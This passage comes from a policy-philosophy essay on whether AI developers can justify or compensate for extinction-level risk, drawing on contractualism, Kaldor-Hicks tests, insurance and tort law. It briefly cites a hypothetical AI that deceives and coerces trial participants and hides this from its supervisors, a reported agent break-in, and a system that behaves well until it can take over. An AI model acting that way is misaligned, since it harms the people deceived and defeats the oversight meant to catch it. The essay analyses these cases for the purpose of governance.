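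The ex ante version favors the 2% project. With the same utility numbers as before, expected utility falls from 6.80 to 6.76 for the person on $200,000 and rises from 5 to 5.88 for the person on $20,000. His complaint against cancelling the project is stronger than hers against going ahead, so she could not reasonably reject the project on grounds of welfare alone, though she might still object that nobody asked for her consent.

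The project looks much worse when judged ex post. If it fails, each person has died for the sake of a higher income, and no one's wish for more income outweighs that. But if the project would also cure fatal diseases, cancelling it leaves victims too. A patient who dies of a curable cancer has lost as much as someone of the same age killed by AI. The contractualist then faces equally serious complaints on both sides and needs some other reason to choose, such as the difference between endangering people and failing to rescue them.

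Neither version explains very well why extinction seems especially bad. A project that gave each person a separate 2% chance of death would almost certainly kill about 160 million people, while the original 2% project would probably kill nobody but might kill everyone. Each person's prospects are the same under both, so the ex ante contractualist treats the two projects alike. Some ex post contractualists count a victim's complaint in full only if there is bound to be a victim. They would object more to the project with separate risks, because the original has a 98% chance of killing nobody.

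Frick also requires that each stage of a decision be justifiable when it happens. Suppose doctors could develop a vaccine only by running a fatal experiment on a few children chosen by lottery. Before the draw, this plan might improve every child's prospects. But afterward the doctors would have to kill particular children, and they could not justify that to those children. Under the same requirement, an AI company whose system began to escape its controls halfway through a project could not rely on the odds that made the project look reasonable at the beginning.

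He also says that contractualism covers only part of morality, so an act that passes his test might still be wrong for other reasons, possibly including the number of deaths.

### Why would eight billion people not agree?

Without a veil of ignorance, fully informed people are unlikely to all accept the gamble, because differences in age, health and income give them different interests even when they agree about the facts. A developer therefore probably can't avoid these disputes by appealing to unanimous agreement. Someone's answer can also change during her life. Ben would wait at twenty, but by eighty he might be as impatient as Ana, and a new group of twenty-year-olds would then have its own reasons for delay.

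Choosing behind a veil of ignorance would give a single answer for Ana and Ben, but it would overrule one of them. In the earlier example with a 30% risk, Ana wanted to launch at once and Ben wanted to wait about eight years. Someone with an equal chance of being either, who counted years of life as Bostrom's formula does, would launch at once for any risk below about 35%, because Ana would lose more from delay than Ben would gain. At 30%, Ben would therefore face more than twice the 13% risk at which he would choose to launch.

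Many people also think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view generally favours an earlier launch, because worse-off people tend to have less to lose and less time to wait. But who gets priority depends on who counts as badly off. If having few years left makes a person badly off, Ana gets priority. If about seventy years make a full life and later years add little, Ben gets priority, because Ana has already had a full life and he could lose fifty years of his.

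Bostrom rejects the idea that a life can be complete at seventy. He thinks much of the idea's appeal comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age, which superintelligence might end. He may be right, but someone who still thinks seventy or eighty years is enough hasn't miscalculated. Others may not want to live in the future that superintelligence might bring. In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom argued that life could stay meaningful after machines had taken over all necessary work, but Häggström suspects that most readers would react to its scenarios with "yuck".

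More information would settle some of these disagreements, such as how dangerous a system is or how soon it could cure heart disease. It would not change Ben's age or give everyone the same view of a good life. Rawls could get unanimity because his veil of ignorance leaves the choosers with no differences to argue about, so, as he observed, one person picked at random could choose for all of them. The people an AI project endangers do have those differences, and some would refuse for rational reasons.

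## How does the Kaldor-Hicks test handle risks to life?

In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins persuaded many economists that science can't compare one person's satisfaction with another's. This seemed to prevent them from recommending any policy that hurt somebody, even the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, tariffs that had kept grain prices high and enriched landlords. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that an economist could recommend repeal if the people who gained from cheaper bread could compensate the landlords and still be better off. He thought politicians should decide whether the landlords actually received compensation. John Hicks supported the idea the same year.

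Suppose repeal would make bread cheaper but lower rents. 1,000 workers would each pay up to £3 a year for the cheaper bread, and ten landlords would each need £200 a year to make up for the lower rents. Repeal passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the workers' £3,000 exceeds the landlords' £2,000. If each worker paid the landlords £2, the landlords would lose nothing and each worker would still be £1 better off. But repeal passes the test even if the workers pay the landlords nothing.

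If the factory owner installs his gas tank and pays his neighbours nothing, they are in the same position as the landlords, for whom few people feel sorry. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) says that most people by then rejected the test unless the winners actually pay. If they do pay, nobody ends up worse off and there is little to object to.

Hicks later argued that losers need not be compensated for each change, because over many such changes people who lose from one will gain from others, and nearly everyone will come out ahead. That may be true of tariffs, but a person killed by one change cannot gain from later ones.

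Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test has a logical fault, because a change and its reversal can both pass it. For example, suppose plan A gives Carl two loaves and his neighbour Dora one cheese, while plan B gives Carl one loaf and Dora two cheeses. Both like to eat bread and cheese together. If they switch from plan B to plan A, Carl gains a loaf and could give Dora most of it. She would then have a cheese and most of a loaf, which she prefers to two cheeses, so the switch passes. If they switch from plan A to plan B, Dora could give Carl most of her extra cheese, and he would prefer that and his one loaf to two loaves, so that switch passes too.

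An obvious repair is to require that a change pass the test and its reversal fail it. But Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that this stricter test can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, as Broome recounts in *How to value a person's life* (2022). Economists usually apply the test by adding up what winners would pay and subtracting what losers would need, using today's prices. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that this total can be positive even when the winners couldn't compensate the losers, because large payments would change those prices. This hardly matters for a small project such as a new bypass, but it could matter a great deal for a technology that doubles everyone's income.

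### Pricing a risk instead of a death

The Kaldor-Hicks test measures a loss by the smallest payment that would make up for it. If a project will kill a man at once and he can't leave money to anyone, no payment is large enough, because he won't be alive to spend it. The test then seems, as Broome points out, to reject every project that kills anybody, even one that spares millions of people great suffering, and hardly anyone would accept that.

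E. J. Mishan proposed a solution, most fully in *Evaluation of Life and Limb* (1971). Governments rarely know in advance whom a project will kill. The project slightly raises each person's risk of death, and people will accept that increase for a finite sum. Mishan therefore added up the sums people would accept for the risks and left the deaths themselves out of the calculation.

For example, suppose a tunnel is worth $50 million to the people who will use it, and building it will kill one of the 10,000 workers. Each worker would accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death for $1,000. Compensating all the workers would cost $10 million, so the tunnel passes the test. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life for these workers.

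Governments estimate this value by asking people what they would pay for safety or by observing what they pay for things like smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

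The wage evidence is disputed. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post, attacks a newspaper's story about lumberjacks who receive an extra $1,000 a year for a one-in-1,000 risk of death. Citing the economist Peter Dorman, it denies that there is any evidence that deadlier jobs pay more. Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, says that the published estimates vary wildly. He jokes that climbers who pay $60,000 to attempt Everest, with what he took to be a 20% risk of death, must value their lives at minus $300,000. If Dorman is right, the $10 million figure behind Jones's calculations has weaker support, although surveys that ask people directly don't depend on wages.

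Even a sound figure applies only to small changes in risk. Shulman and Thornley use it to assess a $400 billion programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points, and they value the American lives saved at $646 billion or more. Each American's risk would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which is not far from the risks that the wage studies and surveys cover. The 2% project would raise each person's risk by about 36 times as much as the programme would lower it.

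### One victim, known or unknown

Broome thinks Mishan's method is illegitimate even for small risks. Suppose a computer has worked out which tunnel worker will die and the name is in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, the risk is valued at $10 million and the project passes the test. If somebody opens it, the named worker will refuse any compensation and the project fails, even though the tunnel, the number of deaths and the victim are the same.

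He shows the unfairness more clearly with the example of a government that plans to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease. Only a government laboratory can diagnose the disease, and officials already know some of the results. If they keep the names secret, they can compensate everyone cheaply for a small risk. Mishan's method would also rank a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person. And if people ignore a risk of one in ten million, the government of a country of 50 million could kill five of them at random and count the cost as zero.

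Mishan's defence was that each person is the best judge of his own interest, so the price he sets on a risk has to stand, even if he misjudges the odds. Broome replies that someone who knows only the odds is still ignorant of whether he will die. The worker who is going to die has an interest in refusing every offer, but doesn't know it. The government doesn't know who he is either, but it does know that someone will die and that no sum would compensate him. Broome therefore calls valuing that death at any finite sum "a deliberate and unfair use of people's ignorance".

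Several economists published replies in 1979. James Buchanan and Roger Faith argued that one project is better than another only if there is "expressed or revealed unanimity of all persons affected". Usher (1985), in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, quotes this reply and agrees with them against Broome. On their view, if all 10,000 workers know the risk and take the $1,000, the tunnel is an improvement for all of them at the time they choose, and the later death doesn't change that.

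This is a good defence of the tunnel if the workers really are asked and paid. It doesn't help the officials at the treatment centre, who get agreement by hiding what they know. It also does little for the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires neither agreement nor payment. Buchanan and Faith have in effect replaced a compensation test with a consent test that would give every worker a veto.

Broome thinks the test can't be used to judge any project that kills people, so he doesn't conclude that the tunnel is wrong. He compares money to roses. No number of roses could compensate a person for a major loss, but that shows only that roses are a poor way to measure the loss, not that every project causing one is bad. Money can measure more losses than roses can, but it can't measure a death. If the winners can compensate every loser, and do, the project is good. If they can't, the test gives no answer,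 and they never can when somebody dies. *Regulation, Compensation, and the Loss of Life* (2012) likewise argues that once a policy can be expected to kill someone, it is much harder than economists typically think to establish that the winners could compensate the losers.

Broome's cases are most persuasive when somebody is certain to die, because the government then knows that no payment will be enough. The 2% project would probably kill nobody, so a government that approved it would know only that payment might turn out to be impossible. A defender of Mishan can therefore more easily argue that the prospects are what matter.

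In *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, Linnerooth (1982) agrees with Broome that money is a misleading measure because it is worthless to a dying person without heirs. But she thinks it is legitimate to price a risk in advance as long as the risk is small. Her objection applies to large risks, so whether it covers the 2% project depends on how large a risk has to be before money becomes a misleading measure.

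### How much money would one person need?

The break-even formula can answer this if it is turned around. Instead of fixing the benefit and solving for the highest acceptable risk, fix the risk and solve for the payment. Suppose a woman must face a probability p of death. In return she receives a higher income for as long as she lives, and she gets nothing else from the project. She has no heirs, so the money is worthless to her if she dies. The payment exactly compensates her when

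(1 − p) × u(after payment) = u(now).

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

u(after payment) = u(now) / (1 − p).

As before, v is the value of a year of her life as a multiple of what she spends in a year, so u(now) equals v. Let c be her income after the payment as a multiple of her income today. With Jones's utility function, the answer is

c = e<sup>x</sup> with log utility, and

c = 1 / (1 − x) when gamma is 2,

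where x = v × p / (1 − p).

If v is 6, a 2% risk gives an x of about 0.12, so her income must rise by about 13% with log utility and 14% with a gamma of 2. A 10% risk gives an x of about 0.67, so her income must rise by 95% with log utility and triple with a gamma of 2. The table shows the income she would need as a multiple of her current income.

| Risk of death | v = 6, log utility | v = 6, gamma of 2 | v = 50, log utility | v = 50, gamma of 2 |
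|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.66 | 2.02 |
| 2% | 1.13 | 1.14 | 2.77 | No payment suffices |
| 5% | 1.37 | 1.46 | 13.9 | No payment suffices |
| 10% | 1.95 | 3.00 | 259 | No payment suffices |
| 15% | 2.88 | No payment suffices | About 6,800 | No payment suffices |

When gamma is 2, no payment suffices once x reaches 1, which happens at a risk of 1 / (1 + v). If v is 6, this ceiling is about 14.3%, and the required payment rises steeply just below it. She would need nearly ten times her present income at a 13% risk and 43 times at 14%. At 15% she would refuse any amount. If v is 50, the ceiling is 1/51, or just under 2%, so a woman who would accept a 1% risk in return for twice her income would refuse the 2% project at any price.

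The ceiling exists because extra money has bounded value to her. With v = 6 and gamma = 2, her utility today is 6, and unlimited wealth could raise it only to 7. If her chance of surviving is below six-sevenths, no payment can compensate her for the risk. With log utility there is no ceiling, since enough money could raise her utility to any level. But for a 50% risk she would need about 400 times her present income, and a company could not pay everyone that much.

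So the Kaldor-Hicks test can fail because of the risk to one person, even before considering the possibility that everyone dies. Once that risk exceeds the highest she would accept for any amount of money, making the winners richer doesn't help. She can still place a finite value on her life. She might gladly take a 20% risk of death for an operation that gave her decades more to live. A developer who could deliver those years might compensate her with them, but not with money.

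The formula supports Linnerooth's view that the usual method, multiplying the risk by the value of a life, works for small risks. Jones uses this method to price a 1% risk at $100,000, which is 1% of a $10 million life. Using his earlier figures, for a woman who spends $40,000 a year and has 40 years left, the formula gives $100,000 with log utility and $103,000 with a gamma of 2. At 2%, multiplication gives $200,000, while the formula gives $208,000 with log utility and $223,000 with a gamma of 2. At 10%, multiplication gives $1 million, while the formula gives $1.5 million and $3.2 million respectively. At 15%, multiplication gives $1.5 million, but with a gamma of 2 no sum would be enough.

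Because the compensation a person needs rises faster than the risk, the test also favours spreading risk across many people. With v = 6 and gamma = 2, ten people on $40,000 who each face a 1% risk would need about $26,000 a year between them. One person who faces a 10% risk would need $80,000 a year, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Linnerooth observes that a government that follows such prices will protect a few people in great danger even when it could save more lives by protecting many people in slight danger.

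Broome agrees that spreading a risk can be fairer, but he thinks the test favours spreading it because money is worth less to a person who is less likely to live to spend it, which has nothing to do with fairness. An extinction risk falls equally on everyone, so for a given number of expected deaths among similar people, it requires the lowest total compensation under the test.

If someone wants to leave money to heirs, even certain death can have a finite price. Feldman gives the example of a person who consumes $25,000 a year and cares about his heirs. His choices about small risks imply a value of life of $5 million, but he would need an extra $67.5 million in his estate to be indifferent between living and dying. The price for a known victim can therefore be more than 13 times the statistical value of a life. This compensation requires an heir who outlives him.

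### Paying for safety and being paid to accept danger

The payments in the table are a woman's willingness to accept, the least she would take in exchange for facing a new risk. Her willingness to pay is the most she would give up to escape a risk she already faces. The two sums are almost equal for tiny risks, but the difference grows for larger ones because her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can demand.

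With v at 6 and a gamma of 2, she would pay about 11% of her income to remove a 2% risk and would want 14% more income to accept it. For a 10% risk, she would pay 37.5% and would want 200% more. If v is 50, she would pay half her income to remove a 2% risk, but no payment would persuade her to accept it.

The sum the test uses depends on the baseline. If no AI project exists, the company must be able to pay her what she would accept, and with v at 50 it can't. If the project is already under way and she wants it stopped, she must be able to compensate the people who want it to continue, and she can offer at most half her income. If they would want more than that, stopping the project also fails the test. Then neither starting the project nor stopping it passes, whereas Carl and Dora's plans both did. A company could therefore gain an advantage just by starting first.

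### Whose money counts

Willingness to pay also depends on how much money a person has. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published a report suggesting that the value of a statistical life in each country was roughly proportional to income. Governments of poor countries objected to the implication that an American life was worth about 20 Indian lives. After months of argument the panel changed its summary but not the passage, as Broome recounts in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024). In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency also gave deaths in rich countries a higher value when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions, citing the Kaldor-Hicks test as the reason.

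The effect can be extreme for larger risks. If v is 6 for the middle person and gamma is 2, the three people who spend $20,000, $40,000 and $200,000 a year would need about $1,100, $5,600 and $453,000 more a year, respectively, to accept a 2% risk of death. The richest person spends ten times as much as the poorest but would need more than 400 times as much compensation.

If the 2% project doubles all three incomes, the two poorer people gain $60,000 and could give up about $53,000 of that without ending up worse off. The richest gains $200,000 but would need about $253,000 more to be no worse off, which is more than the other two could give him. So the project fails the Kaldor-Hicks test in this three-person world, although two of the three would choose it and it raises average utility.

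The same arithmetic can favour the rich. Suppose a wealthy backer would pay $1 million a year for a different project that exposes other people to a 2% risk of death and gives them no benefit. That sum could compensate about 930 people on $20,000, of whom about 19 would be expected to die, but only two people on $200,000. The project could therefore pass the test if the backer chose poor people to endanger, even though he wouldn't have to pay them.

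Broome would correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar, since it does her more good. He proposes a year of healthy life as a common measure, since he thinks it is worth roughly the same to a rich person as to a poor one. With that correction, the three people's equal risks would no longer have such different prices. But making this correction requires economists to judge how much good a dollar or a year does for different people, and Kaldor devised his test so that they wouldn't need to.

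## Why can payments not make up for an outcome nobody survives?

When a factory accident kills a worker, the owner can pay his widow. Broome may be right that no sum could compensate the worker himself, but the money keeps his children housed and fed. If a project kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation. It can be paid only before the outcome or if everyone survives.

### Two projects with the same odds

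Suppose again that each person faced an independent 2% chance of death. The number of deaths would almost certainly be within 50,000 of 160 million, and the roughly 7.84 billion survivors would have twice their old incomes.

The survivors could do a lot for the bereaved. Paying $50,000 for each death would cost $8 trillion, or an average of about $1,020 per survivor. An insurer could also collect the money in advance by charging everyone an average of $1,000. It would know almost exactly how many claims to expect, though not who would die.

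The same insurance would be useless against the original project, because nobody would have a claim unless everyone died. The insurer would then owe $400 trillion, fifty times what it had collected, and its staff, shareholders and customers would all be dead.

| Outcome | Who could pay | Who could receive | What money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lots, about 160 million die | 7.84 billion survivors, the company and insurers | Victims' families | Food, housing, care and schooling for the families |
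| Shared risk, everyone lives | Everyone who gains | Anyone | Anything on sale, but nobody has a death to make up for |
| Shared risk, only ten scientists in Antarctica live | Ten people | The same ten people | Almost nothing, because nobody is left to make or sell things |
| Shared risk, everyone dies | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |

When people face separate risks, the winners and losers live in the same world, so the winners can pay the losers, but when everyone shares one extinction risk, either everyone survives or everyone dies, and there is never a winner who could pay a loser. If a Kaldor-Hicks test is applied ex post, once the outcome is known, the project therefore passes if everyone lives, because nobody has lost, and fails if everyone dies, because nobody has won.

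Payment also stops working if only a few people survive. The ten scientists might inherit every bank account on Earth, but they couldn't buy food because nobody would be left to staff or supply the shops.

How much a person minds the risk of dying with everyone else, compared with the risk of dying alone, depends on whom she cares about. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model people who face a yearly chance m of dying alone and a yearly chance M of dying with everyone else. A selfish person discounts next year's consumption by about m + M, so only the total risk matters to her. A person who cares equally about every member of her family line discounts by about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. If births just replace deaths, m and b cancel out and only M remains, because children can carry on a family after one member dies but not if the same event kills them too.

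### Paying people before anyone knows the outcome

Money can still make a shared risk acceptable in advance. Suppose Elena and Farid each spend $40,000 a year and have log utility. Elena values a year of life at 50 times her annual spending (v = 50), and Farid values it at six times his (v = 6). To accept a 2% risk of death, Elena needs 2.77 times her present income, or about $111,000, while Farid needs 1.13 times his, or about $45,200.

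The project would give Elena and Farid $80,000 each if they survive. That is $31,000 less than Elena needs and nearly $35,000 more than Farid needs. He can pay her $31,000 every year, which leaves about $3,800 a year for them to share. In a population of people like Elena and Farid, all on the same income, such payments could satisfy everyone as long as no more than about 53% were like Elena.

Farid could promise to pay only if humanity survives. This condition doesn't make the promise worth less to Elena, because the calculation already assumes that money is worthless to her once she is dead. Paying her before the gamble would be harder, since his income wouldn't have doubled yet. He would have to borrow, and a lender who might not live to collect the debt would charge more interest.

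Small payments in advance are possible, though. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If AI does end the world by then, he will already have had the use of the $100.

Elena and Farid's bargain fails if the risk rises from 2% to 2.1%, because their doubled incomes no longer cover what they both need to accept it. At 5%, Elena alone would need about $556,000 a year, but they would have only $160,000 between them. If there is a limit to how much extra money is worth to her, as there is when gamma is 2, no payment would persuade her to accept even the 2% risk.

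Elena might also object for reasons other than her own welfare. She might think that no company may gamble with her daughter's life, or that the company has no right to make a decision like this. She could then refuse even if she agreed that the project would be good for her. An economist could record her price as infinite, but she isn't holding out for more money.

Someone would also have to make Farid pay. If the gamble succeeds, he has his $80,000, and the Kaldor-Hicks test doesn't require him to give up any of it. A government could tax him, but it might find it harder to tax the company. One reader commenting on Gabriel Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* warned that a corporation able to kill millions would become a geopolitical superpower and might care much less about national laws. If that's true, the company's promise to share the gains would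 be hardest to enforce if the gamble succeeds, which is the only case where anyone would be alive to collect.

### How large is the bill?

Jones values a life at $10 million, which puts the price of a 1% risk of death at $100,000 a person, more than the US GDP per person of $85,000. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion.

No AI company could pay that. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would need about 490 years of revenue to compensate Americans alone for a 1% risk. The 2% project would cost at least twice as much. A whole year's revenue would cover a risk of about one in 49,000. Yann LeCun gives one in 10,000 as an upper limit, and even that risk would cost $340 billion.

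The $34 trillion is the price of the danger before counting any benefits. Farid would not need a cheque from OpenAI if its technology had already doubled his income. So a company whose product makes most people much richer might owe money only to people like Elena, while one that kept most of the gains for its shareholders would owe nearly everyone.

The $10 million figure may also be wrong for this kind of risk. It is based largely on wages, and a roofer who takes a dangerous job expects his children to survive him and inherit his savings. He would probably want more money to accept the same risk of death if his children would die too. But he also fears leaving his family grieving and poor, and extinction would leave nobody in that position. I expect the first effect to be larger for most parents, but wage data can't show whether it is.

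Jones himself uses the $10 million for a different purpose, to work out how much a society that is going to develop AI anyway should spend on making it safer. He treats society as one person who divides her income between consumption and safety work. She should keep adding to her safety spending until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the benefit she would get from consuming one more dollar. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much an extra dollar of safety spending lowers the risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of her life once the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it comes later.

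In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Half of that risk remains however much is spent, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade. The figure is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

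Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. By his approximation, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth in the main case, but only 30 cents' worth if the initial risk is 0.1%.

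Growiec and Prettner seem to contradict this. They argue that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, because they may not live to enjoy the future, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. Their argument fits a danger that continues year after year whatever people do. In Jones's model, the danger comes once, and a larger risk means safety work can remove more risk, so spending on it rises. If most of the danger from AI lies in a single transition to superintelligence, Jones's model fits better.

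Safety spending doesn't compensate anyone for the risk that remains. In Jones's main case, ten years of very heavy spending still leave a 0.67% risk of extinction. If a life is valued at $10 million, compensating each American for that risk would take $67,000, or about $23 trillion in total.

### Why lawsuits and insurance do not deter extinction

Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, normally discourages people from imposing risks on others without paying for them. A factory owner who expects to pay damages for an explosion has a reason to repair a leaking tank. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants the prospect of damages to be the main restraint on AI developers. But he accepts that ordinary damages fail for the largest disasters, because the award would bankrupt the company or the courts would no longer function. AI executives already have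 a strong reason to avoid extinction, since it would kill them, but the prospect of a lawsuit afterward gives them no further reason, because nobody would be left to sue or be sued.

Damages become a weaker deterrent well before extinction, once the harm exceeds what a company can pay. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but is more profitable. Under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, which gives the developer a reason to take good precautions because they might protect it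 from liability. That helps with a $5 trillion disaster, but neither rule helps with extinction, because no court would be left to apply it.

Insurers can't take over the risk either. Two of the classic criteria for an insurable risk are that losses are random and that the largest possible loss is one the insurer can bear. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces the criteria to Berliner's work in 1982. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that even the best-insured companies have at most about $20 billion of cover. The spare capital behind all property and casualty insurance in the United States totals about $1.1 trillion, roughly 3% of Jones's $34 trillion. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which gives him a reason to find a role for insurance, but he calls existential risks "obviously" uninsurable.

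For large disasters that most people survive, the industry could raise more money by pooling its resources. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies, along with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens. A proposal in Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, which would also give them a reason to watch one another. Trout argues that such measures could indirectly lower the risk of extinction, to the extent that the same failures cause both survivable disasters and extinction.

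He also mentions that a government could act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on the danger they create. For extinction, this premium would really be a tax on risk, since nobody would be left to make a claim. The government could spend the money on safety, and developers would have to pay while everyone was still alive, which is not true of damages. The rate would be hard to set because experts' estimates of the risk range from 0.01% to 99.9%.

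### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil also proposes making developers pay early through punitive damages, which go beyond the harm a victim has suffered. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe too large to insure, with average damage of $1 trillion, so the expected cost was $2 billion. Weil would have the company pay that amount to the victims as punitive damages, which adds $20 million to each person's compensation.

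This is a way to deter companies, but it compensates hardly anyone for the catastrophic risk. The hundred plaintiffs would receive 201 times what they lost, while everyone else the system endangered would receive nothing. Weil accepts putting deterrence ahead of compensation. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear plants and required them to carry insurance. Weil rejects a similar model for AI because he thinks it makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims.

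The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be a good test of Weil's idea. OpenAI's agents did limited damage to one company, but a jury would have to decide how likely the same failure was to end in catastrophe. Weil admits that this is very hard to estimate, but replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury at least sees how a particular system failed.

The law is another obstacle, because American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the ordinary damages. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his scheme. Insurers may resist it, since *Underwriting the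 Agent Economy* notes that limiting or banning punitive damages is one way to make liability easier to insure.

Even with a new law, the awards might be too large to collect. Weil's $1 trillion is a low figure for a catastrophe that kills everyone. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all Americans would come to $3,400 trillion, so damages for a 0.2% chance of that would be $6.8 trillion. A developer might be unable to pay that much after a near miss, just as it couldn't pay for the catastrophe itself. The court could still take everything the company had, which would frighten its investors, but the company would again have no financial reason to prefer a 0.2% risk of extinction to a 2% one.

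The scheme also depends on near misses. If a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, there will be no small harm to sue over. Weil concedes that liability works poorly if companies expect few such warnings. Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the discussion of his post, Weil answered that courts should award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. That rule is sensible, but a jury would need to know a great deal about AI safety to apply it.

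Ramakrishnan has a more practical worry, that the threat of lawsuits may discourage companies from investigating the dangers of their own models, because plaintiffs can use the findings as evidence against them. The public depends heavily on these companies to discover the dangers. He concludes that liability needs to come with regulation that gives government or independent experts the power to check what developers are doing before harm occurs.

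Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would partly address this worry. A developer would need cover that grew with its models' dangerous abilities, and an insurer that doubted a model's safety could refuse to provide it. The developer would then have to satisfy the insurer before training or releasing the model, even if the developer expected no near misses. But neither the insurer nor the developer would have to pay out after extinction, so the insurer's only financial reason for caution would be the smaller disasters that might come first.

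### People who are never born

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone would still have a reason to object if Farid and everyone like him paid, and every living person accepted the 2% risk in return.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Further-loss views add that it is bad for there to be no more people. Derek Parfit, who held a further-loss view, compared three cases: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would also destroy the whole human future. Torres, who holds an equivalence view,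 thinks the second war is worse only because it kills more people.

Some of what extinction would destroy matters to living people, and they can include it in the price they ask. An astronomer whose colleagues outlive her can leave them her observations, but after extinction nobody would finish the work. A grandfather may care more about his family continuing than about his own last ten years. Compensation in advance can cover these extra losses if people would accept a higher payment for them. But the grandfather may reasonably doubt that any amount of money can substitute for having descendants.

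Nobody can compensate people who are never born. A company could set up a trust fund for future generations, but the fund would have beneficiaries only if humanity survived, and those people would have lost nothing.

Jan Narveson, who defends an equivalence view, holds that we have no duty to keep humanity going. If extinction prevents a woman from being conceived, she never exists to miss her life, so it is hard to say whom the company has wronged. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result using Scanlon's contractualism. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it did no involuntary harm to people alive now. The 2% project would fail that test today because it would kill people who never agreed to it. But if everyone alive had agreed, Finneron-Burns's argument implies that nobody could reasonably object on behalf of the unborn.

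In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh describes future people as stakeholders without representation. They can't vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue or pay us to protect them. Leigh assumes here that their welfare counts, and he finds it hard to believe that extra lives worth living have no moral value.

Ordinary cases give his side some support. A company that buries poison in a barrel that will leak in 200 years wrongs the people it will injure, even though none of them is alive yet. Narveson could answer that those victims will exist, while the people whom extinction prevents never will. But most people also think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony. If a child's future misery can count against creating her, Narveson needs to explain why a good life can't count in favour.

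Further-loss views have their own awkward result. Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime, even though everyone might refuse freely and nobody would die early. Few people would call a childless couple guilty of even a small part of such a crime. I think the unborn probably have no claim, because only somebody who could be wronged can have one. The end of humanity can still be very bad, just as it would be bad to lose every painting in the world even if all the owners had agreed to burn them.

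That loss is even harder to price. Jones cautiously assumes that society cares about one future generation the size of today's population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average adult today. Optimal safety spending then rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. But Leigh cites an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. If each of them counts even slightly, they outweigh everyone alive, and no benefit to the present generation could justify the 2% project. Economists could reduce that weight by discounting the future at 5% a year, but Leigh points out that at that rate Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all eight billion people alive today.

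## Could a majority or its government authorise the risk?

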